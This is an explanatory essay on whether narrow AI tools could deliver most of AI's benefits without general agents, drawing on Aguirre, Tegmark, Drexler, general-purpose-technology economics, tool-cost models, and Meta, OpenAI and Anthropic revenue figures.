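# How much of AI's promised value narrow tools could deliver

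## What does it mean to say that narrow tools could deliver most of AI's benefits?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do what people do by thinking, such as recognising a face or planning a route. For most of the field's history, each system did only one job, such as playing chess. In recent years companies have also built general-purpose models, which learn from enormous collections of text and images and can do many different jobs, such as answering questions about tax law and writing poems. Several of those companies now aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence would go further and outperform everyone at most of that work.

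A number of scientists and campaigners want to stop short of AGI because they doubt that anyone could control it. They argue that specialised tools would still deliver most of the medicines and economic growth that AI's builders promise. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against a race to AGI, launched a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Several signatories made the same argument. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry, who saw "simply no need" for it.

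A narrow-only policy permits specialised AI and forbids general agents, or general systems above some level of capability. It would give up little benefit if specialised tools can do nearly everything people want from AI, but a lot if they can't. The benefit given up is whatever the policy would lose or delay compared with a world in which companies build general agents and the agents work safely. This comparison favours general agents because it leaves out the danger that led people to propose the policy.

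People who say that narrow tools could deliver most of AI's benefits don't all mean the same thing by "tools", and they rarely say what "most" is a share of. Both terms need to be defined before anyone can estimate how much would be lost by relying on narrow tools alone.

### Narrow tools, assistants and agents

A narrow tool is an AI system built for one task or domain. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, only predicts the shape a protein will fold into, based on its chemical sequence. A general assistant is a general-purpose model that answers questions and drafts text across many domains while a person directs each step. ChatGPT was a general assistant when most people first used it. A general agent is a general-purpose system that plans and carries out long tasks with little human direction. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became an early, limited general agent in 2024, when the company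 let it look at a computer screen, move the cursor and click.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI emphasizes that an agent accomplishes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that calls a search engine and a program that works alone towards a long-term goal may both be called agents. The definitions above are therefore a choice, and other writers use different ones.

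A narrow system can still be highly autonomous. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI systems separately on generality, autonomy, how much they can affect their surroundings, and how complicated their goals are. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction, and scores it from 0, where the system can act only as its user dictates, to 5, where it does everything without oversight. A Waymo robotaxi can only drive, but it carries passengers without a human driver. That fits the paper's description of level 4, which is full independence in certain circumstances only. The first ChatGPT would discuss almost any topic but did nothing until someone typed. A law against autonomy would therefore ban the robotaxi but not the chatbot, and a law against generality would ban only the chatbot.

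Turning an assistant into an agent is easier than turning a narrow system into a general one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and setting its developers give it. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars by itself. Turning the first into the second may only require giving the existing model access to the account.

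### What Aguirre's Tool AI includes

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has made a more detailed case than most for stopping short of AGI. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and capability. He worries least about systems that are strong in only one of these, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, or AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Systems that combine two are more useful and riskier, and people would have to work hard to manage them. He wants to rule out AGI, which combines all three, and calls the remaining systems Tool AI.

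Aguirre argues that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little", for roughly three reasons. Current systems are already powerful, and people have barely begun to use them. Some of the most capable systems are narrow and take little computation to train. By his figure, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, the general model that OpenAI released in 2023. And the world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, who need better instruments rather than artificial colleagues. He concedes that cures for all diseases "will take longer" without AGI and calls this a real loss, though he thinks it is worth accepting while nobody can build AGI safely.

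The AlphaFold figure shows that an excellent narrow system can be built with few resources, but not that narrow systems cover most of what people want. The point about scientists is stronger, and it is probably where the two sides really disagree. Narrow tools will deliver much of the benefit if research is held back by a shortage of instruments, but not if it is held back by a shortage of researchers.

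The bigger problem is that Tool AI covers much more than "narrow tools". Aguirre allows general, clever "oracles" that answer questions but take no action, and general systems at human level, provided they aren't superhuman. He also allows composites of several AI components and ordinary software, designed so that people can follow what they are doing and only the whole system is both general and highly capable. His conditions concern control. People must keep the important decisions, and anything autonomous must come with a guarantee that limits what it can do, ideally with a numerical probability of failure.

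So his claim is logically weaker than it sounds, because Tool AI can do everything narrow tools can and also includes general assistants. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think that a world with only narrow tools, such as AlphaFold and flood forecasting, would miss most of AI's benefits. More recently, in the summary accompanying the Future of Life Institute's 2026 podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he has leaned towards "purpose-built" tools. Although that sounds narrower, a purpose-built tool can still contain a general model.

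The stronger claim has defenders. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that specialised technology has already produced a world that would look magical to a visitor from the seventeenth century, and that it shows no sign of nearing its limit. On this account, specialised AI could deliver self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases. The historical point is fair, but the post's title leaves out the general intelligence that this progress relied on. Every specialised machine since the seventeenth century has depended on people who decided what to build and fixed it when it broke. The dispute is over whether narrow AI could cure most diseases with people still doing that work.

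Aguirre acknowledges that his middle category poses a practical difficulty, because pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be deliberately poor at planning, or training oracles to avoid questions about what to do. Both would presumably make the systems less useful, and his small estimate of what humanity would lose ought to include this.

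### What Tegmark's 95% counts

Max Tegmark, the institute's president and an AI researcher at MIT, put a number on the slogan in November 2025, in a talk titled "The 95% AI" at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. A listener could easily think he meant that tools offer 95% of AI's benefits.

In Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, the 95% is first the share of Americans who would rather have AI tools than superintelligence, and then part of the name for a class of systems. Tegmark describes three "superpowers", which are domain intelligence, generality and autonomy. The "95% AI" consists of controllable tools with one or two of them, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars. The text is a summary that an AI system wrote from an AI-generated transcript, and it carries a warning saying so, so its exact wording is unreliable. In it, Tegmark lists benefits of these tools, from safer roads to drug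 discovery, but the summary contains no measurement of their share of AI's total benefits, so it gives no basis for reading the 95% as that share.

The figure of 95% of people probably comes from a poll. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, of whom only 5% wanted expert-level or superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", leaving 95% who did not say so. In the press release by Hardin, Tegmark says that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which is a reasonable summary of the result if a race means going as fast as possible.

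The poll does not show that people want tools *instead of* superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks the results down further: 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% said that developers should go ahead only after confirming that they can control it. Another 31% chose neither of those answers nor the fastest option. Someone who wants superhuman AI once it is safe has not rejected it in favour of narrow tools such as AlphaFold. The organisation behind the poll also has a strong view on the answer, but a bigger problem here is that the question was not about benefits.

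Tegmark had made the same case on the same stage a year earlier, without a number. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* quotes him promising an "amazingly inspiring future" with tool AI and calling AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". The later version, with the figure, added a reading of public opinion and a good title but left the claim about benefits unchanged.

### The opposing promise

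The people building general systems take the other side. The best-known statement of their hopes is *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can independently complete tasks that take days or weeks. Developers could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Such a system would combine all three of Aguirre's properties. Amodei expects it to transform five areas of life, with biology and health first on his list, and he focuses on the first five to ten years after it arrives. He also says that all of this could easily be wrong.

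Sam Altman at OpenAI and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind have also bet, through their companies, that the largest gains will come from very capable general systems. They don't always sound sure of the outcome. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Amodei said that AI would help cure cancer, while Hassabis said only that life after AGI would be "uncharted territory". Aguirre quotes Altman describing the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said both that AI may soon contribute more to progress than anyone else in nearly every field and that humanity may lose control of it.

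Not every large developer wants the autonomous version. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that are designed for particular problems, tend to focus on a single domain and are not highly autonomous. Microsoft calls this superintelligence, though some of it might well fit what Aguirre calls Tool AI.

### Three things that "most" could measure

Even if both sides agreed on which systems count as tools, they could still disagree about the share of the benefits, because "benefits" can refer to three different quantities. The first is economic output, the value of the goods and services that AI helps people produce. The second is human welfare, meaning longer and healthier lives and whatever else makes a life go better. The third is time, or how soon a benefit arrives.

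The share of AI's benefits that narrow tools deliver can vary widely depending on how it is measured, as an invented case shows. Suppose general agents would do exactly two things. They would automate office work, which adds $990 billion a year to output, and find a vaccine that adds $10 billion a year and saves 500,000 lives a year. Narrow tools would never automate the office work, but they would find the same vaccine ten years later than general agents would.

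| What someone measures | Share that narrow tools deliver |
|---|---|
| Yearly output, once the vaccine exists in both worlds | 1% |
| Lives saved each year, once the vaccine exists in both worlds | 100% |
| Lives saved during the ten years of waiting | 0% |

Every figure in the table follows from the same facts. An advocate of tools can leave out the five million deaths caused by the ten-year wait by looking only at the world after the vaccine arrives. An advocate of agents can reduce the vaccine's share of the benefits to almost nothing by counting dollars. Extra income also improves welfare, by an amount that depends on who receives it, so a careful estimate would be lower than the table's 100%. It would be easy to invent the opposite case, in which the narrow tools provide the money and the agents save the lives.

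Aguirre switches between the three. In his heading he promises "(almost) everything humanity wants", which is about welfare. His concession on cures is about time. For output he relies on the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4-generation language models were by themselves "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". This is one economist's opinion about general models, so it can't support a case for narrow tools. It also gives no share of the benefits, because Webb does not say how much growth there would be with AGI.

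Amodei's promise is largely about speed. He and Aguirre could agree that people will one day cure most diseases and disagree only about when. The loss would then be a delay, which would matter a great deal to anyone who is ill now and much less to people not yet born.

### Specialised models with general parents

Many specialised systems now start as general ones. Developers "distil" a large model by training a smaller one to reproduce its outputs, often on a limited set of tasks, so that the system can run on cheaper hardware. Keep The Future Human welcomes this trend. Aguirre also sketches a recipe in which developers spend half of their computing budget on a general model and the other half on making it superhuman in a narrow range of tasks, so that its general abilities cover gaps in the narrow training. A developer might want that for driving, which he calls only "nominally" narrow because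 a self-driving car needs a lot of knowledge about the world before it is reliable enough to trust with lives.

Tegmark's plan goes further. As Nextgov reports it, people would write the specification for a tool, and a powerful, untrusted AI would write the code along with a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. People would need to check only the proof. The finished tool might be very narrow, but the AI that wrote it would be very capable and quite possibly general.

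"Narrow" can describe what a system does or how its developers made it, and a narrow-only policy needs to specify which. For example, engineers might distill a small model that reads X-rays from a large general model. A rule about use would permit the small model. A rule that stopped all new general models tomorrow would probably permit it too, since engineers could still distill it from an existing one. If that rule had taken effect ten years ago, there would have been no large general model to distill it from.

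## Must AI systems be general for AI to be a general-purpose technology?

Economists often call AI a general-purpose technology, like steam and electricity, but a technology can be general even if every machine that uses it does only one job. So even if these technologies produce huge gains because they are general, it doesn't follow that a rule against general AI systems would throw those gains away. A better argument against a narrow-only policy is that it may be too expensive to build a separate tool for each of the thousands of jobs that one general system could do.

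### The electric motor

The theory of general-purpose technologies comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who in 1995 described technologies with the potential for "pervasive use in a wide range of sectors" and with "technological dynamism", meaning that they keep getting better. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) uses a later wording of Bresnahan's with three conditions: many industries use the technology, it can keep improving, and it lets the industries that use it make inventions of their own.

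The third condition matters most. An ordinary invention raises output once, and further investment in it then brings less and less. A general-purpose technology sets off a loop. Motor makers build a better motor, appliance makers design a washing machine around it, and sales of the washing machine give motor makers a reason to improve the motor again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019), following the 1995 theory, points out that this loop is weakened because much of the gain from each invention goes to firms other than the inventor. Motor makers and appliance makers each earn little from the other's inventions, so both tend to invest less than would be worthwhile for the economy as a whole.

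Electricity first powered street lights and street railways, and later washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators. The electric motor was general because designers could put it into many different machines, and nobody had to invent a universal appliance that did the work of them all.

The electric motor also changed factories, as the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners began by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and changing nothing else, which gained them little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

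AI's counterpart to the electric motor is the method of training software on data, together with the chips that run it. Software for forecasting floods and software for reading mammograms can share both, and a policy that allowed only narrow tools would leave both legal. The policy might still slow their improvement, because customers of general models pay for chips and research that narrow tools also use. How much it would slow depends partly on whether general or narrow systems bring in most of the revenue.

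The comparison fails in one respect, because a motor can't wash clothes until someone builds a washing machine around it, while a general model can often translate a letter or fix a spreadsheet without anyone building a product for that task.

### Testing the claim on AI

The best evidence that a technology is general-purpose takes decades to arrive, so Goldfarb and colleagues looked for an earlier signal in job advertisements. They searched 202 million American postings from 2010 to 2019 for those that listed skills in any of 21 emerging technologies, from 3D printing to quantum computing. Machine learning, the family of methods in which software learns from examples, was one of the 21.

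They scored each technology in four ways. The first two were the number of research jobs that mentioned the technology and the fraction of its jobs that were in research. The other two used the Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration that economists normally apply to incomes. It runs from 0, where every industry has an equal share of the postings, to 1, where a single industry has them all. They calculated it once for all jobs and once for research jobs only, reasoning that research jobs in many industries are a sign of invention in those industries.

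In 2019 machine learning had the most research postings, spread very widely across industries. It ranked only fifth for the spread of job postings overall, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and an older way of organising software. Five related skills, such as data science, appeared in many of the same postings, so the authors concluded that the whole cluster was relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. They caution that the method ranks technologies without setting a threshold for qualifying, and that a posting shows what a firm intends to do rather than what it achieves. In 2010, machine learning would have failed the test of widespread use.

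Cockburn and colleagues thought that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, might be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, which is useful mainly because it helps people invent other things. The economist Zvi Griliches gave the classic example in 1957. He called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing, because seed companies could use the technique to breed a different variety for each locality. A method of invention can be narrow. Brain scanning, for example, transformed research on the brain but did nothing for aerospace. By contrast, Cockburn and colleagues thought self-driving cars could spread widely without changing how people do research.

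One study sorted 95,840 scientific publications on AI, from 1990 to 2015, into robotics, learning systems and the older approach of programming with logical symbols. After 2009, research on learning moved quickly into journals outside computer science. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, the number of papers on learning systems rose by 18% in computer science, 123% in medicine, 133% in biology and 258% in neurology, but fell slightly in mathematics. These counts show that researchers in many fields took up the method, but not whether they discovered more as a result. The study's 13,615 AI patents were much more concentrated than the papers, with 77% in computing and only 2% in medicine.

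Both studies are useful for this question mainly because they describe AI before ChatGPT. Cockburn and colleagues observed that recent advances had needed a lot of human planning and applied to fairly narrow problems, such as recognising faces or playing Go. Much of the machine learning that firms were hiring for in 2019 must have been similarly narrow. AI was therefore already behaving like a general-purpose technology when nearly all of its products were specialised.

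In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) argued that language models count as a general-purpose technology even without the rest of machine learning. They had both people and GPT-4 rate a database of 19,265 tasks that make up American occupations. A task was "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality.

| Who rated the tasks | Exposed to a language model alone | Exposed once software built on the model is included |
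|---|---|---|
| People | 15% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 14% | 56% |

The figures in the table support the case for specialised products much better than the case for doing without general models. At least two-thirds of the exposure depended on extra software, some of which nobody had yet written, just as the motor's value depended on appliances. But every product of this kind has a general model inside it. Casetext, for example, sold a research tool for lawyers that was built on a language model.

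They are also rough guesses about what was technically possible. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The raters knew language models well but mostly didn't know the jobs, and barbers came out as surprisingly exposed. The raters had text-only models in mind and counted the ability to handle images as extra software. Many models now have that ability built in, so the line between the two columns has probably moved since 2023.

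### Why the gains arrive late

If AI belongs in the same class as electricity, its early effect on the economy may be disappointing. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain this as partly a fault of measurement. Economists usually measure technological progress as total factor productivity, which is whatever growth remains after they subtract the contribution of capital and labour:

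productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Firms adopting a new technology also produce things that the statistics miss, such as trained staff and redesigned procedures. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make $10 million of goods a year. The firm assigns ten of them to spend a year reorganising the work around AI, and the other 90 make $9 million. The statistics show the same amount of labour and 10% less output, so measured productivity falls, although the ten have made something valuable. The next year all 100 go back to production, and the new procedures help them make $12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third. This overstates the improvement, partly because the previous year looked worse than it was and partly because the statistics don't count the new procedures as an input. A graph of the error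 in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the missing investment from firms' stock market values. If a firm buys computers and its market value rises by more than the computers cost, they attribute the difference to unrecorded assets. With this correction for computer hardware and software, they put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. For AI, they found effects that were "small but growing". The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, which is a strong assumption for technology shares.

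Earlier work describes the same pattern. In the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, growth slows or even reverses while firms build what a new technology needs, and picks up only afterwards. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared electricity with information technology and found a stronger slowdown in the computer era. Electrification took about a generation to pay off in factories.

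The J-curve doesn't favour either narrow or general systems. A hospital that buys a mammogram reader has to decide which scans a radiologist still checks, and a law firm that buys a general assistant has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. A firm with 50 narrow tools may need 50 small reorganisations, but one large reorganisation could easily be harder. The curve is also a convenient excuse for weak productivity figures, which one would expect if the gains were on their way, but also if AI didn't work very well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, which they associate with the economist Robert Gordon.

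### Drexler's collection of services

So far, the method for building tools has been general, and people have decided which tools to build with it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could also make those decisions without becoming a single general agent. He called the result comprehensive AI services.

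Drexler's argument starts from how people build AI. They collect data, choose a design, train a system and test it, and developers can automate these tasks one at a time. Eventually the available services include one that develops new services. If a customer then asks for something no existing tool can do, that service builds a tool that can. Together, the services can take on nearly any job, as a city full of specialists can, although no single service can do everything. Drexler thinks people miss this possibility because they confuse the ability to learn a skill with the ability to use it. The system that trains other systems doesn't have to be the one that performs surgery, and neither needs long-term goals of its own.

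I find the first half of this hard to fault as logic, but coordination is a real problem for it.

A shipping company needs more than a service that translates contracts and another that books cargo space. Someone also has to divide the work, notice when part of it fails and change the plan. People doing this may become the bottleneck, but a service that does it starts to look like a general agent. Drexler answers that planning can also be a limited service, one that proposes options and leaves the choice to people. That seems workable for monthly decisions, but much less so for decisions that come up every few seconds.

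Drexler's proposal would complicate a rule that allowed only narrow AI. Each service might pass, including the one that builds the others, since it does only one job, yet the collection could acquire almost any skill. The rule would have to specify whether it applied to each service or to the whole collection. Aguirre's Tool AI, which allows composite systems that people can follow and control, comes closer to accepting Drexler's design than a strict narrow-only policy does.

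For language tasks, developers have mostly moved from narrow models to general ones since 2019. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a single broad model now handles translation, classification and coding, which used to require separate models built by experts with specialised data. An obvious reason for the shift is that one model can be cheaper than hundreds.

### The cost of ten thousand tools

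Cost is the strongest objection to relying on narrow tools. Even if a specialised tool could do any given task, no one may be willing to pay to build it.

How much of AI's value narrow tools could deliver depends heavily on what each tool costs. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 10,000 tasks, and the task ranked *i* is worth $1 billion divided by *i*. The first task is worth $1 billion, the second $500 million, the hundredth $10 million and the last $100,000. Together they are worth about $9.8 billion. Suppose also that developers build a tool for a task only if the task is worth at least as much as the tool costs.

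At $10 million a tool, only the tools for the top 100 tasks are worth building. They deliver about 53% of the total value, and the other 9,900 tasks, together worth $4.6 billion, get no tool. At $100,000 a tool, all 10,000 are worth building. Developers spend $1 billion in both cases, but the cheaper tools cover 100 times as many tasks.

The result also depends on how evenly the value is spread across tasks. The next table keeps the total at $9.8 billion and changes only the distribution. In the middle column, a task's value is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank, so the top task is worth about $49 million and the last about $500,000. In the final column, every task is worth the same amount, slightly less than $1 million.

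| Cost of each tool | Share delivered if value falls with rank | Share if it falls with the square root of rank | Share if all tasks are worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 53% | 4% | 0% |
| $1 million | 76% | 49% | 0% |
| $100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Expensive tools deliver much more of the total value when it is concentrated in a few tasks than when it is spread evenly, because an evenly spread total leaves hardly any single task worth the cost of a tool. If a task's value fell with the *square* of its rank, 24 tools at $10 million each would deliver more than 97% of the total. The case for narrow tools therefore depends on either the tools being cheap or a few tasks being worth most of the money. Driving looks like one of those few. Office work looks more like the middle column, with many small tasks that differ from one firm to the next.

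The method for breeding hybrid corn was general from the start, but each local variety still had to pay for itself. Griliches found that seed companies first bred varieties for the places where the market was best, and that farmers in much of the American South waited years longer for theirs.

A general system also costs money. Suppose one could do all 10,000 tasks in the first example as well as narrow tools do, with no further work. Narrow tools at $10 million each leave $4.2 billion after costs, so the general system would be the better buy at any price below $5.6 billion. If narrow tools cost $100,000 each, the general system would have to cost less than $1 billion to be the better buy. Real general systems also need testing and extra software for many jobs, which raises their cost. But they can do tasks that come up only once, which nobody would build a narrow tool for at any of these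 prices.

The price of a narrow tool also depends partly on general models. Eloundou and colleagues expected language models to make specialised software cheaper to build by writing code, labelling data and generating artificial training examples. Banning all general models could push the price of narrow tools back up, and some smaller tasks would no longer be worth building tools for. Banning only general agents would still let engineers use general assistants to help build narrow tools.

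## Has AI earned more from specialised or from general systems?

Specialised systems have probably earned more so far, but sales of general systems are growing much faster. The first claim is hard to prove because most firms that have specialised AI use it to improve a business that sells something else, such as advertisements, films or plane tickets.

Choosing advertisements is the clearest case of a task that earns many times what its specialised tool costs. Machine learning also makes money in less visible ways. Video services predict what each subscriber will want to watch so that fewer cancel. Banks score card payments for signs of fraud and block the most suspicious, which reduces their losses. Airlines forecast demand and raise the price of the last few seats. Retailers forecast sales at each shop so that they hold less unsold stock, and delivery firms plan shorter routes. These firms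 rarely report how much of their income depends on the software.

### How a better prediction becomes revenue at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all of its money from advertising. When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software first narrows a huge stock of ads to a shortlist. A ranking model then estimates how likely the person is to click on each ad or buy the product. The software multiplies that probability by the advertiser's offer for a click or a sale, adjusts for the ad's quality, and shows the ad with the highest score.

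Suppose 1,000 people each see one advertisement. A shoe shop offers Meta $40 per sale and a concert promoter offers $30. Half the people are runners, who have a 2% chance of buying the shoes and no chance of buying a ticket. The other half are music fans, whose chances are the reverse. A crude model that doesn't distinguish between the groups estimates that everyone has a 1% chance of buying either product. By that estimate, the shoe advertisement is worth 40 cents per view and the concert advertisement 30 cents, so everyone is shown the shoes. Ten runners buy them, and Meta earns $400.

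A better model shows the shoes to the runners and the concert to the fans. Meta still earns $400 from the shoe shop and now earns another $300 from ten ticket sales. Its revenue per advertisement rises from 40 cents to 70 cents without anyone seeing more advertisements. A real auction usually charges the winner less than its full offer, so advertisers keep some of the gain. They may then spend more, because each dollar now brings them more sales.

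Meta reports the number of advertisements shown and their average price separately. For 2025, it reported revenue of $200.97 billion, having shown 12% more advertisements than in 2024 at a 9% higher average price. Together, those increases imply that advertising revenue grew by about 22%, which matches the rise to $196.2 billion that the trade publication PPC Land reported. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta took in $60.8 billion, 28% more than a year earlier, after showing 14% more advertisements at a 12% higher price.

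It is much harder to say how much of this growth came from better predictions. The number of people using Meta's apps each day rose by only 3% in the year to June 2026, so each person must have seen roughly a tenth more advertisements. Some of that may be due to AI, because better recommendations keep people scrolling for longer, but Meta can also put more advertisements between posts. According to Marketing Brew's *Meta's ad revenue climbs amid immense AI push* (2026), Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, attributed the 2025 increase in price to stronger demand from advertisers. Demand might have been stronger because the advertisements worked better, or because shops had more money to spend.

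Meta's own tests come closer to isolating the effect. PPC Land reports that a new ranking model raised conversions on Instagram (purchases or other actions advertisers wanted) by more than 2%. Another change raised conversions from advertisements for apps by nearly 3%. Briefly's *3 advertising stats from Meta's record holiday '25 period* quotes Li on a later round of changes, which together raised clicks on Facebook by 3% and conversions on Instagram by 1%. These results cover different products and periods, so they can't be added together, and Meta chose which ones to announce.

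Even so, small percentage gains are worth a lot at this scale. A change that raised all of Meta's advertising revenue by 3% would have added about $5.9 billion in 2025, more than Anthropic's entire revenue of $4.6 billion that year.

Meta's ranking system is a narrow tool, since it only predicts how people will respond to advertisements, but it is becoming more general within that domain. PPC Land reports that since 2023 Meta has merged about 100 separate models into larger ones, which can apply what they learn in one part of its business to another.

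### What OpenAI and Anthropic have sold

OpenAI and Anthropic sell general models directly, so their revenue is a much cleaner measure of what customers pay for AI. Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* and Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) all draw on that filing.

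OpenAI is still private, and many of its reported figures come from unnamed sources. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has given annualised revenue for the end of each year since 2023. Annualised revenue, or the "run rate", is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a growing company it is higher than its revenue over the past year. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* cites her figure for 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. The latest figure, in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), comes from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources.

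| Company and period | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2023 | $41 million | Company filing, in Daily Sabah |
| Anthropic, revenue in 2024 | $386 million | Company filing, in Daily Sabah |
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing, in Daily Sabah |
| Anthropic, revenue from January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company filing, in Anews |
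| Anthropic, run rate on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company filing, in Prothom Alo |
| OpenAI, run rate in 2023 | $2 billion | Chief financial officer |
| OpenAI, run rate in 2024 | $6 billion | Chief financial officer |
| OpenAI, run rate in 2025 | Over $20 billion | Chief financial officer, in Financial Express |
| OpenAI, revenue from July to September 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed person, in The Straits Times |
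| OpenAI, run rate in November 2026 | About $50 billion | Unnamed people, in EconoTimes |

The two run rates aren't comparable. Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* explains that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI does not. In September 2026 this difference led several news outlets to overstate OpenAI's run rate by about $20 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, OpenAI told investors that its revenue had grown by 70%, and they applied that growth to an August estimate of $40 billion to get nearly $70 billion. The true figure was about $50 billion. If the 70% was right, the starting figure by OpenAI's own method was only about $29 billion, so the August estimate was probably too high as well.

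Friar has since confirmed the September figure on the record. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a reposted article openly hostile to the company, acknowledges this.

### Level and growth

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and OpenAI had $6.7 billion, according to Mint. Together they had $18.3 billion, compared with Meta's $60.8 billion in the same quarter.

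Without machine learning, Meta would still have earned some of that money by selling advertisements targeted by age and town, as newspapers and television channels did for decades. But specialised AI at Meta alone matched both general-model companies if it accounted for 30% of Meta's revenue. That share seems likely for a business whose software chooses which advertisement each person sees, though nobody outside the company can check it. The total for specialised AI would also include revenue at Google and Amazon, whose advertising depends on such software, and at banks, airlines and retailers. The total for general AI would be larger than $18.3 billion as well, because Google and Microsoft sell general models of their own, but it would have to be several times larger to change the answer.

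Revenue from general systems, however, is growing faster. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while Meta has been growing by 20% to 30% a year. The increase is also larger in dollars. The two general-AI companies had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from roughly $5 billion a year earlier. That increase of $22 billion is larger than the $13.3 billion that Meta added in the year to the second quarter.

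Extrapolating these trends very far would be unwise. Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, though revenue would still more than quadruple in a year if growth continued at that rate. OpenAI's run rate did not grow between September and November, and EconoTimes reports that the company was nearly 20% below its own projections. OpenAI still expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to unnamed people cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

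The gap in profit is wider than the gap in revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it had to rent expensive computing power at short notice. Meta made an operating profit of $18.8 billion in the second quarter, although its costs rose 55% in a year. Meta is also building general models, so its falling margin doesn't show that choosing advertisements has become less profitable.

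### McKinsey's forecast and its survey

Revenue measures only what AI has already earned. *The economic potential of generative AI*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in June 2023, estimated what AI might eventually be worth. McKinsey thought generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code, could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across 63 business uses. It thought other AI and analytics could add $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion a year. On those figures, about four-fifths of the value would come from other AI and analytics, which are older and mostly specialised.

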